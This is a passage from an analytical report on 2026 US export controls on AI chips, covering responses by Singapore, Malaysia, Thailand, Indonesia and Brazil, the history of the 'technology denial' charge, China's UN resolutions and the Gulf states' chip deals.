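Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it would act against businesses that used the country to get round them or that broke Singapore's own laws. The police and customs were investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, which can be an offence in Singapore regardless of the buyer's status under US law. Singapore can therefore punish much of the conduct that worries Washington without conceding that a US regulation binds anyone on its territory. A week later Wong went somewhat further. He repeated that Singapore was not there to enforce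 foreign controls, but AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) also reports him saying that his government would ensure that local businesses complied with them. There is little difference between enforcing the controls and ensuring that businesses comply with them, but the distinction is probably useful to both governments.

Wong played down the commercial damage. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its worldwide chip revenue to Singapore, but customers there used only about 1 per cent of the chips, because most went straight to other countries. Wong thought Singapore could manage a loss of transshipment business and was more concerned about the chips that companies used at home. His ministers asked for "trusted access" to those chips. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, on 17 November. They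 agreed to work on practical arrangements and spoke of a shared interest in clear and consistent rules.

Singapore's one real protest came from its home affairs ministry, which said that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). If that is right, the United States listed Singapore as a diversion risk after doing little to help it investigate diversion. Teo did not press the point and asked people to judge the relationship as a whole.

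This approach quickly won praise. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for economic affairs, told reporters that he wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". None of the other four governments had received a comparable invitation. The invitation did not remove the licence requirement, and Helberg's department does not issue the licences. The United States was also asking Singapore to define good practice while presuming, by listing it, that shipments there needed extra scrutiny. These positions are consistent only if Washington trusts the government but distrusts some of the companies, in which case it would be more accurate to list companies than countries.

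Singapore was meanwhile promoting international rules for AI. At the event where she answered questions about the chip controls, Teo compared AI to aviation, in which manufacturers, airlines and international bodies share the work of keeping flights safe. She cited a recent call by Singapore, Norway and Finland for practical steps such as reporting safety incidents.

### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that her government was "prepared" for the rule. She said it did not want to be a hub for moving American goods on to China and would look more closely at companies, especially data centres. Ang's report of the interview quotes no objection from her to the listing. CNBC's headline mentioned both the chip restrictions and higher US tariffs, which she was also preparing for. A trading country that expects to negotiate over both has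 a reason to be agreeable about the one that harms it less.

Indonesia said that it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect operations and investment. Its cooperation with American investigators earlier in 2026 was more telling. Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

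An Indonesian minister could cite the raid as proof of good faith and ask what more the country should have done to stay off the list. An American official could cite the empty racks as evidence that chips bound for Indonesia do go missing, and that a search after delivery comes too late. Both would be right, because the Indonesian government cooperated but could not prevent the problem. A licence requirement is a reasonable response to that, although it also burdens every other Indonesian buyer.

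### Malaysia helps with enforcement and asks for names

Malaysia had more money at stake than any of its neighbours. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that data centres accounted for 43.9 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

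That half is about 700 megawatts. For comparison, an H100 with its share of servers, networking and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the new limit on computing for Chinese companies, about 760 H100s, corresponds to

$$760 \times 1.4 \text{ kW} \approx 1.1 \text{ MW}$$

Much of the 700 megawatts presumably runs ordinary cloud services, which the limit does not cover. But almost any Malaysian data centre with a serious Chinese AI customer would exceed the limit.

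Malaysia's government changed its position within three days. On 10 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia was not investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian arm because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had formally asked for an investigation. On 13 November, with new US controls widely expected, his ministry said that it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. A deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, then told parliament that the authorities would conduct this review under Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Since July 2025, Malaysian law had required a permit for US AI chips leaving the country.

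Johari also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) says that he planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once the Americans had officially communicated what they wanted. The full text of the rule was about to appear in the US government's official journal, so he may have wanted an authoritative interpretation that a Malaysian ministry could pass on. When the United States put Megaspeed and six affiliated companies on its trade blacklist, Malaysia acted within days. Goh (2026), in *US AI chip blacklist*, says that it urged data centres to cut ties with the seven companies, while The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) says that it ordered them to. An order would go further, because Malaysia would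 be using its own authority to enforce an American list.

CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that by December Johari had asked the United States to name the firms buying the chips, because Malaysia could not enforce the new rules without those records. "How do they expect us to enforce if we don't even know", he asked parliament. This resembles Singapore's complaint about the FBI. In both countries the Americans wanted help with enforcement but, according to the host governments, were slow to share what they knew.

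Malaysia is partly responsible for the gap in its records, however. It does not require a licence to import AI chips, nor does it require data centres to disclose their end users. It could change both policies on its own. Keeping such records would have put off some of the customers who made the boom possible, which may be why Malaysia was not already doing so. US licence applications will now provide much of the missing information, but US law generally keeps them confidential, so Malaysia would still depend on the US government being willing to share it.

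Banks had acted before either government did. Three days before the announcement, Teoh's banking sources estimated that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres, and expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in a week as investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed. Lenders can act on a US rule whether or not they think it is legitimate. One banker said that none would deal with a company once the US had opened an investigation into it.

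### What did Anwar accept?

On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described the American terms to parliament in a way that does not match the rule. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying that chips American companies produce in Malaysia "cannot be exported to other countries except the US", subject to existing agreements. He said Malaysia could accept this, but not any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

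The November rule contains neither condition. It controls advanced chips going into Malaysia and the computing that data centres sell with them. It does not reserve the output of Malaysian factories for American buyers. Doing so would be drastic, because companies such as Intel assemble and test chips in Malaysia for customers worldwide.

Anwar may have been talking about a different negotiation. He said he had put Malaysia's position to President Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, whose office handles tariffs and trade agreements, not export controls. In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia committed to cooperating with American export controls, which could be one of the "existing agreements". But that agreement does not confine Malaysian-made chips to the US market either. Anwar also compared the condition to a Saudi investor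 in Malaysian oil wanting the oil sent to Saudi Arabia for processing, which suggests he did mean the products of American-owned factories.

He may instead have been summarizing the actual rule, under which chips that enter Malaysia cannot be re-exported without American permission. This reading better fits his later description in The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), where he speaks of restrictions on American chipmakers dealing with or selling to China. Neither government has published a text that settles the matter, and until one does, his words are poor evidence that Malaysia has conceded anything about its factories.

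Anwar rejected limits on Chinese investment that the rule does not impose, so he could take a firm stand at home without breaking with Washington. He was hedging, because he wanted Malaysia to stay open to Chinese chipmakers while its data centres met American conditions. His position is weaker on data centres, because the US rules do restrict those that are Chinese-owned or have large Chinese customers. If he also meant to protect Chinese investors in data centres, he will have to negotiate that with Washington.

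He seemed to be preparing to respond. On 6 December he said that Malaysia was still negotiating and that he had sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect tens of thousands of workers. He had discussed the restrictions with Wong, hoped to raise them with Indonesia's president, and argued that a common position in ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, would strengthen their case. Four of the five newly listed countries are ASEAN members, but they compete for the same data centres, and Singapore, which Helberg had just praised, has reason to wonder whether it would do better alone.

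### Brazil looks for a reason

Brazil's government began by assessing how the US rule on chip sales would affect the country, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, says the rule puts at risk a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and the private data centres it hopes to attract with an incentive package called Redata. Washington can approve or refuse each sale by its own security criteria, so Queiroz does not call the rule an embargo.

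Brazil's position is unusual because the state itself may need an American licence to equip a public research supercomputer, whereas most of the discussion in South-East Asia has been about private operators, some of them foreign. American officials would probably grant the licence, but the finance ministry would have to commit money before it knew, and the scientists' timetable would depend partly on Washington. Brazilian talks with Huawei over AI hardware give the government a possible alternative, though Washington has made using Huawei's chips legally risky.

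*Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (Lucas, 2026) emphasises that Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for never explaining why Brazil was included. It suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre project at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, intended for TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese.

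If the Pecém data centre is the reason, listing all of Brazil is a clumsy response. The worldwide limit on computing for Chinese-headquartered companies already covers a Brazilian data centre that serves ByteDance, and the older licence requirement covers chips that ByteDance buys for itself. The rule also exempts social media recommendation systems, which are a large part of what TikTok would run. Listing the country would add protection mainly if a local owner were hiding who its customers were, or if chips bought for Pecém were likely to end up elsewhere. Both are possible, but the United States has not claimed either.

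Brazil's chip listing came without a stated reason, so Brazilians are left to infer one. In July 2025 President Trump threatened Brazil with a 50 per cent tariff and linked it to the prosecution of former President Jair Bolsonaro. The listing may have nothing to do with that dispute, but Brazilian officials have no published evidence with which to rule out a connection. Singapore and Malaysia at least have public information about Megaspeed to consult. Of the five cases, Brazil's most clearly fails the standard that a rule-maker should give reasons to those it binds.

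### Are American cloud companies easier to police?

The most specific complaint about unequal treatment came from business. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) quotes an unnamed source in Thailand's technology industry who expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to suffer least, because of the exclusion for American-owned companies. A Thai operator has to wait for a licence. It must also find out who owns each customer and whether that customer is renting the capacity to someone else, which requires new systems and specialist staff. If it turns doubtful customers away, expensive chips sit idle. Companies that want to be sure of getting the newest chips may therefore move to an American provider.

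The source may have a commercial interest in this claim, but the reasoning is sound. Customers choose a cloud provider partly by what it can promise to deliver next year, and a provider whose supply depends on case-by-case decisions can promise less. This would hurt a Thai company even if every application were eventually approved. The Nation Thailand's source also expects Chinese cloud companies in Thailand to turn to Chinese-made chips. If they do, the rule would shift some of the market to American firms and some to the suppliers it was meant to disadvantage.

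The reply is that American ownership makes a company easier to police. US authorities can subpoena its records, question its executives and prosecute them without another government's help. Amazon or Microsoft also has a worldwide business to lose, whereas someone who wants to divert chips can set up a small company, order as many chips as possible and abandon it. Checking buyers before the chips leave makes most sense for small companies like this.

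This reply explains why a new company with no record should need a licence when Microsoft does not. It is much weaker when applied to an established operator such as YTL, which has a stock-market listing, lenders and a partnership with Nvidia, and would lose nearly all of its chip business if Washington blacklisted it. The United States can also inspect foreign companies where the host government agrees, as it did at Megaspeed. American ownership does not guarantee good conduct along the rest of the supply chain. The investigation in which Singapore most wanted the FBI's help involved Super Micro, a US-based server supplier.

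Nationality is thus a rough substitute for whether US authorities can see what a company does with its chips and whether the company has enough to lose. Despite its faults, the diffusion rule let a company from a middle country show both by accepting vetting and security conditions. Singapore is asking for something similar in its request for trusted access. If Washington extends the exemption to foreign operators that file the same reports and admit the same inspectors, its argument that the exclusion is about policing will look sincere. If it refuses, the suspicion that the exclusion protects American market share will be hard to dispel, particularly as the administration openly wants the world to use American technology.

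### Compliance under pressure

The tone in 2026 was mild partly because the restrictions carried an accusation of diversion. Poland could protest against its quota without seeming to defend anyone, but a Malaysian minister who attacked a rule against smuggling would have drawn questions about smugglers. The Europeans also had more bargaining power. The listed countries face penalties if they tolerate evasion, so their polite statements are weak evidence of what ministers believe. Anwar came close to saying this when he told parliament that Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its chip industry.

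Governments' actions before November 2026 are better evidence. Singapore opened its investigation in February 2025, Malaysia introduced its permits that July, and Indonesia raided Megaspeed's subsidiary before it faced any licence requirement of this kind. All three were under some American pressure, so these actions do not prove that they felt obliged to act, but they do suggest that the governments thought it was in their own interest not to be known as places where chips disappear. On the standard of results, then, the United States has more support than the phrase "technology denial" suggests, at least for stopping smuggling.

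The objections concern other standards and vary by country. Poland wanted similar cases treated alike, Brazil lacks an explanation for its listing, and Singapore and Malaysia asked for clearer rules. Only Anwar has sought something like a collective voice, by proposing a common ASEAN position. The United States could meet most of these demands without giving up the controls. It could publish its evidence on each country, say what would get a country off the list, and share importers' names with governments that agree to keep them confidential.

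The harder disagreement is about lawful Chinese customers. Ministers in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia have endorsed the fairly narrow norm that companies should not lie about where chips go or use those countries to evade the law. A Malaysian data centre that openly rents computing to a company in Shenzhen does not break that norm, and until November 2026 US officials treated remote access as outside export controls. The grace period for existing customers of this kind ends in February 2027. Host governments that were willing to help find missing chips will then have to decide whether to help Washington end a business they invited in.

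## Where does the charge of technology denial come from?

The charge of "technology denial" is decades older than AI chips, though ministers in the five listed countries mostly avoided the phrase in November 2026. Indian officials used to call the world's main export-control groups "technology denial regimes". The neutral term is "supplier regimes", meaning groups of exporting states that agree on what to withhold from others. India and Brazil spent much of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s trying to buy things that these exporters did not want them to have. China now uses the arguments of that period against controls on AI.

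### Four groups of exporters

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year to prevent a repeat, and their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Australia Group followed in 1985, after Iraq bought chemical ingredients and equipment from foreign companies, many of them Western, and used the resulting weapons against Iran. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a Cold War committee through which Western states had kept technology from the Soviet bloc.

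| Regime | Began | Covers | India joined | Brazil joined | China joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment | no | 1996 | 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological items | 2018 | no | no |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Rockets, drones and their parts | 2016 | 1995 | no |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 2017 | no | no |

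None of the four is a treaty. The members agree on a list by consensus, then each writes it into its own export law and decides on its own licences. In the nuclear, missile and chemical groups, a member that refuses a sale tells the others, and they are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. So if Germany turns down a Brazilian institute's order for a precision machine tool, Japanese and French makers may become reluctant too. The institute gets no hearing in any of the three countries and may never learn the reason for the refusal.

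The lists also spread into the laws of countries that had no part in writing them. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control exports that could help build weapons of mass destruction. Many governments adopted the regimes' lists because drafting their own would have been slow and difficult. Malaysia and Singapore did this, though neither belongs to any of the four regimes.

Outsiders object that exporters wrote rules for importers in private, then admitted new members only when every existing member agreed. Exporters answer that a state is entitled to refuse to help build a weapon, and that its refusal achieves little if a competitor fills the order. Their best example is Iraq's chemical weapons, which killed Iranians and Kurds, so looser controls had not served the developing world well.

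### India and the Cray

In the mid-1980s, India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but US officials worried that it could also help to design nuclear weapons. According to Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a record from the upper house of India's parliament, K. Natwar Singh, minister of state in the foreign ministry, told members that Washington would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the larger XMP-24. The XMP-14 had one processor and the XMP-24 had two of the same kind. Singh said that the XMP-14 met India's needs, and that the two governments would consult regularly so that later sales kept up with the technology. His account differs from the story often told, in which the United States flatly refused.

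A minister defending a purchase would naturally say that it was good enough. The conditions of the sale mattered as well as the model, because the United States barred India from using the Cray for space or nuclear research. A later sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore collapsed in the early 1990s after years of negotiation, when the computer was already out of date.

India had meanwhile decided to build its own supercomputer. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, the programme began in 1987, mainly because of delays in getting the Cray for weather forecasting and a firm belief that India could develop the technology itself. The goal was a machine in the gigaflops range, or about a billion arithmetic operations per second. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which the government set up in 1988 to build it, chose parallel processing,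 which would divide the work among many ordinary processors instead of relying on a few extremely fast ones as Cray did.

C-DAC's first computer, PARAM, was ready within three years. *High tech competition* (1993), an article in the Indian science and environment magazine Down To Earth, puts the development effort at 300 person-years and 37 crore rupees (370 million), compared with up to 30 crore for an advanced Cray. For about a quarter more than the price of one imported machine, India had a design it could build repeatedly, and C-DAC went on to sell about 30 PARAMs.

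People who say that denial backfires usually have this success story in mind, and it is largely true. But PARAM was less independent than the story suggests. Its processors were transputers, chips from the British company Inmos that were designed to work in groups, and C-DAC could simply buy them. A parallel machine also reaches its top speed only on problems that divide neatly, so PARAM could be slower in practice than a Cray with the same peak speed.

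Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that India's weapons laboratories, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defence research body, also developed their own supercomputers for strategic use because of the American restrictions. India had always denied that it was seeking a bomb, but in May 1998 it tested several. American suspicion was therefore well founded, though the restrictions had failed to prevent India from developing nuclear weapons.

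American supporters of the policy disputed that PARAM was an embarrassment. Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group that campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought that forcing India to build its own machine vindicated the policy, because a homemade computer did not oblige anyone to sell India a better one. On this view, controls succeed if they delay the buyer and leave it with something worse. But the monsoon forecasters needed the same kind of machine as the bomb designers, so they would face the same delay.

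Cray later returned to the Indian market, and C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, told Down To Earth that the Americans now wanted to stop India from developing a supercomputer industry. Washington thus faced the accusation of holding India back both when it refused to sell and when its companies tried to. Bhatkar's commercial worry was reasonable, since denial had kept a stronger competitor away from his customers. But the accusation is very hard to disprove if both selling and refusing to sell count as evidence of the same intention.

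### The rocket engine

India's other famous case did much more damage. By 1990 its space agency, ISRO, could put small satellites into low orbits. Large communications satellites go much higher, and to launch them ISRO wanted a cryogenic upper stage, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. In January 1991 it signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two engines and the technology to make more.

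The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which neither India nor the Soviet Union had joined. In May 1992 it imposed two years of trade sanctions on the Indian and Russian space agencies under a US statute. Russia gave way in July 1993 and agreed to sell India finished engines but not the know-how. In return, it got access to the market for launching American-built satellites and a larger part in joint spaceflight.

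India argued that cryogenic engines are impractical for missiles. Their fuel boils away unless kept extremely cold, so a crew has to fill the tanks shortly before launch, and no country had deployed a missile that used one. The United States replied that the regime's list covered rocket stages of this size whatever their fuel, and that India had already turned space technology into weapons. India's Agni missile, first tested in 1989, used a solid-fuel motor from a satellite launcher. The American reply was accurate about India's record but did little to show that this engine was dangerous. Indian accounts add that an American company had earlier offered to sell ISRO similar technology at a much higher price, which, if true, suggests that the objection was partly commercial.

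ISRO began developing its own engine in 1994. The first one to fly failed in April 2010, and the next succeeded on 5 January 2014, nearly 23 years after the Soviet contract. In the meantime, India flew its Russian stages and paid the European company Arianespace to launch most of its large satellites.

The lost technology transfer explains only part of the delay. In 1994 police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic work, on spying charges that India's federal investigators later found to be false. The stock of Russian engines also made the Indian one less urgent. Still, the Soviet contract would have given ISRO working designs and Russian engineers to explain them, and with that help the project would very likely have gone much faster.

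### Brazil: one success, one failure and a ban of its own

Brazil's dispute began with reactor fuel. It had ordered its first nuclear power station, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse, expecting the United States to supply the enriched uranium. In 1974 the US authorities stopped making firm new commitments to enrich uranium for foreign reactors, which left Brazil's further plans in doubt. Brazil turned to West Germany, and in June 1975 the two countries agreed on up to eight reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Having both technologies lets a country make its own reactor fuel and also material for bombs.

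The Carter administration pressed both governments to drop those parts of the deal. They refused, but Brazil still did not get Germany's best enrichment technology, the centrifuge, which Germany shared with Britain and the Netherlands. Germany instead supplied a process that never proved practical. In 1979 the Brazilian navy secretly began developing centrifuges. President José Sarney announced in September 1987 that Brazil had mastered enrichment, but a commercial plant did not open until 2006.

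Brazil's case was awkward in the same way as India's. Foreign pressure had helped to create its secret nuclear programme, but the governments applying that pressure were right about what some of the officers running the programme wanted. In 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had apparently dug at an air force base for a nuclear test. Brazil and Argentina then opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors, and Brazil joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later in the decade.

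Brazil's space launcher had no such success. The government approved the project around 1980, and exporters withheld guidance systems and other parts because a satellite launcher can double as a missile. Joining the missile regime in 1995 gave Brazil a formal right to keep its civil programme but did not win it American support. A 2009 US diplomatic cable, later published by WikiLeaks, described a long-standing policy of not encouraging Brazil's own launcher. Two launches failed in the 1990s, and in August 2003 a rocket caught fire on the pad, killing 21 people. The official inquiry into the accident stressed weak management and a shortage of money, both domestic problems. Brazil dropped the rocket in 2016, before it had ever reached orbit.

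In computing, Brazil itself imposed most of the restrictions on its access to foreign technology. A 1984 law reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian companies for eight years. The Reagan administration wanted Brazil to buy more American computers, so it opened a trade case and threatened tariffs. Brazilian businesses paid high prices for outdated machines in those years, and no supplier regime was responsible.

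### Did controls hold countries back?

These cases support a narrow version of the charge. Export controls delayed civil programmes whose technology could also serve weapons, sometimes by many years, and hurt the work of scientists with no interest in weapons. The cases do not show that controls kept developing countries poor. Rockets and supercomputers were a very small part of the Indian and Brazilian economies. India also taxed imports heavily and required permits for much ordinary business until 1991, and Brazil had a debt crisis that would have stalled most of its planned reactors however willing Germany was to supply them.

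Western governments point out that they approve most export licence applications. The US Commerce Department has approved more than four out of five in recent years. The US also eased its controls on India quickly once relations improved. It put about 200 Indian organisations on its trade blacklist after India's 1998 nuclear tests, then removed most of them within three years and the main space and defence bodies in 2011. By then, well under 1 per cent of American exports to India needed a licence.

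Those figures are good evidence that the controls had little effect on ordinary trade, but much weaker evidence about their effect on the people who complain. Approval rates leave out companies that never apply because they expect a refusal, and they count an approval after three years the same as one after three weeks. They also don't show what the buyer first asked for. An application to sell India the XMP-14 would be recorded as a licence granted, although India had wanted the XMP-24.

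### What the treaties promised

The old complaint is partly legal. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, states gave up a class of weapons, and developing countries secured promises about peaceful technology as part of the bargain. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar promise for nuclear energy.)

Article X of the biological convention gives the parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. It also requires them to carry out the treaty in a way that avoids hampering each other's economic or technological development. Article XI of the chemical convention goes further by barring parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves, including those in other international agreements, that are incompatible with their treaty obligations and would impede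 peaceful trade in chemicals. Critics read the reference to other agreements as aimed at the Australia Group. They ask on what basis a private club still screens Iran's purchases if Iran has signed the convention and accepts inspectors.

The exporters cite the same treaties, which also forbid them to help anyone make these weapons. Licensing lets a government check whether an export would do so. The word "incompatible" allows both readings. The exporters' position is weaker on one point, the Australia Group's record. In August 1992, while seeking support for the chemical convention, the group's members committed to review their controls with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied. The group still exists and has since added to its control list.

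The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states that formed during the Cold War, has repeated the complaint for decades. At its 2003 summit in Kuala Lumpur, its leaders noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted. They wanted universal agreements negotiated by all countries, rather than an end to export controls, and until those existed they wanted the suppliers' groups to be transparent and open to all. India, a founder of the movement, led this argument at the UN for years. It then joined three of the four export control regimes between 2016 and 2018, which suggests that it had mainly objected to being left out of them.

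### China takes the complaint to the General Assembly

In 2021 China turned the complaint into a General Assembly resolution. Kristin Huang of the South China Morning Post reported that it was the first arms-control resolution Beijing had proposed since taking its UN seat. In committee, 55 states, including the United States, voted against it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, among them Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the list. The sponsors included China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

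The full UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted a second version in December 2022 and a third on 2 December 2024, the third by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions.

Support thus rose by 27 votes while opposition stayed the same. The UN has 193 members, so the number that did not vote at all fell from

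$$193 - (78 + 53 + 32) = 30$$

to 11. Abstentions fell by only eight, so most of the net gain matches the fall in absences, and the first vote took place on Christmas Eve. Some of the apparent growth in support may be better attendance. Even so, 105 is a majority of all UN members, which 78 was not.

The wording also changed. In 2022 the UN General Assembly noted that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist", and wanted control arrangements open to participation by all states. This was almost word for word the Non-Aligned Movement's position. In 2024 the Assembly complained of "undue and increasing restrictions" and singled out unilateral coercive measures that violate international law. It no longer asked for control arrangements to be open to all states, only for them to be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". The newer text is harder on a country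 that acts alone and easier on the established arrangements. That suits China, which belongs to one of those arrangements and is the main target of American controls.

The United States and its European allies replied that the existing regimes do not impede lawful trade. They argued that controls make such trade possible, because exporters sell sensitive goods more readily when they trust the checks, and that China's resolution would weaken arrangements that keep weapons from spreading. The licence figures support the claim about trade for most goods, though ISRO's experience is an obvious exception. The claim about weapons is hard to reconcile with how little the resolution requires. It is not binding, and it urges states to drop restrictions that are incompatible with their obligations, "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations", so a government that thinks its controls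 are lawful can keep them.

Chinese officials tend to describe the resolution in stronger terms than it uses. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told a UN meeting that the resolution urges countries to lift undue export controls, but the operative paragraphs of the 2024 text do not use those words.

### From reactors to AI chips

China has also done the most to extend the argument to AI. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved a fourth version of the resolution at the end of October 2026. In a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning presents the resolution as a defence of developing countries' lawful right to technology. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time, two weeks after the new American chip rule took effect.

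A second spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, then linked this to AI. He said that AI and other new technologies were developing quickly while the gap between North and South widened, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (万 and 曹, 2026). He condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a "technology iron curtain". He also said that the resolution had again passed by a large margin, but gave no figures. He did not mention chips, but most listeners would have understood that he was referring to them.

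Developing countries have made a similar complaint themselves. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the Group of 77, a UN coalition of developing countries, joined China in rejecting technological monopolies that hinder their development. This complaint is broader than the one about supplier regimes because it covers companies and markets as well as export licences. The five countries that the United States listed in November 2026 have not publicly complained in such broad terms.

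The legal part of the old argument applies poorly to AI chips. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade in chemicals because the parties gave up chemical weapons. No country has given up anything in return for a right to AI chips, so no treaty promises them. China's resolution partly hides this gap by recognising a right of all states to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. That phrase comes from treaties on particular weapons, but the General Assembly has used it outside them. An Assembly vote can show that most governments want such a right, but it cannot create one on its own.

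The complaint about closed groups applies differently to AI chips, because the American limits do not come from a supplier regime. The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural place for them, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The United States therefore set its own thresholds and extended them abroad through the foreign direct product rule. An excluded country has even less say than India had in 1991, and it has no group to join, whereas India and Brazil both eventually ended part of their exclusion by becoming members.

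Of the older complaints, the one about peaceful users applies best to AI chip controls. Brazil's planned public supercomputer is in much the same position as India's monsoon computer, because officials in Washington can delay it over a risk unrelated to the scientists who would use it. Brazil is better off in one respect, because its researchers can rent advanced chips from an American-owned data centre in their own country, whereas the forecasters in New Delhi had no practical way to rent a Cray over a network.

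But Brazil would find it much harder to copy what India did next. In the 1980s the United States restricted finished supercomputers, and C-DAC got round this by connecting many chips that anyone could buy. It needed only three years and 37 crore rupees because it did not have to make its own processors. An AI data centre already consists of many connected chips, and today's controls apply to the chips themselves.

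## What did the Gulf states concede in exchange for chips?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia negotiated directly with Washington for chips. Both promised to invest heavily in the United States. Their leading AI companies moved away from Chinese suppliers, and the UAE accepted American operators and regular audits in its data centres. By July 2026 the UAE government and ten approved companies could import advanced chips without a licence. Saudi buyers still needed one, although the kingdom had pledged almost a trillion dollars.

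### G42 gives up its Chinese partners

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. It used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep both its American and its Chinese partners. A month later Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on the company. By February 2024 G42's investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings.

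In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a security agreement, which they had worked out with the US and UAE governments but did not publish. The chips came slowly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that under Biden-era licences it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. The A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, has a little under a third of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), so this was equivalent to about 6,800 H100s.

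Abu Dhabi received the money in this deal, so the UAE's concession for chips can hardly have been financial. G42 gave up business with China, which relates directly to the risk that worried US officials. But the break was limited to that group of companies, and the UAE's two mobile operators kept working with Huawei.

### A campus in Abu Dhabi, data centres in America

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the same week his administration dropped the diffusion rule's quotas, which would have applied to the Gulf states. On 15 May he announced an AI agreement with the UAE. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* provides for a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. It also commits both governments to making it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, which the UAE wanted.

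According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit, the UAE promised in return to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. The agreement supported an earlier Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

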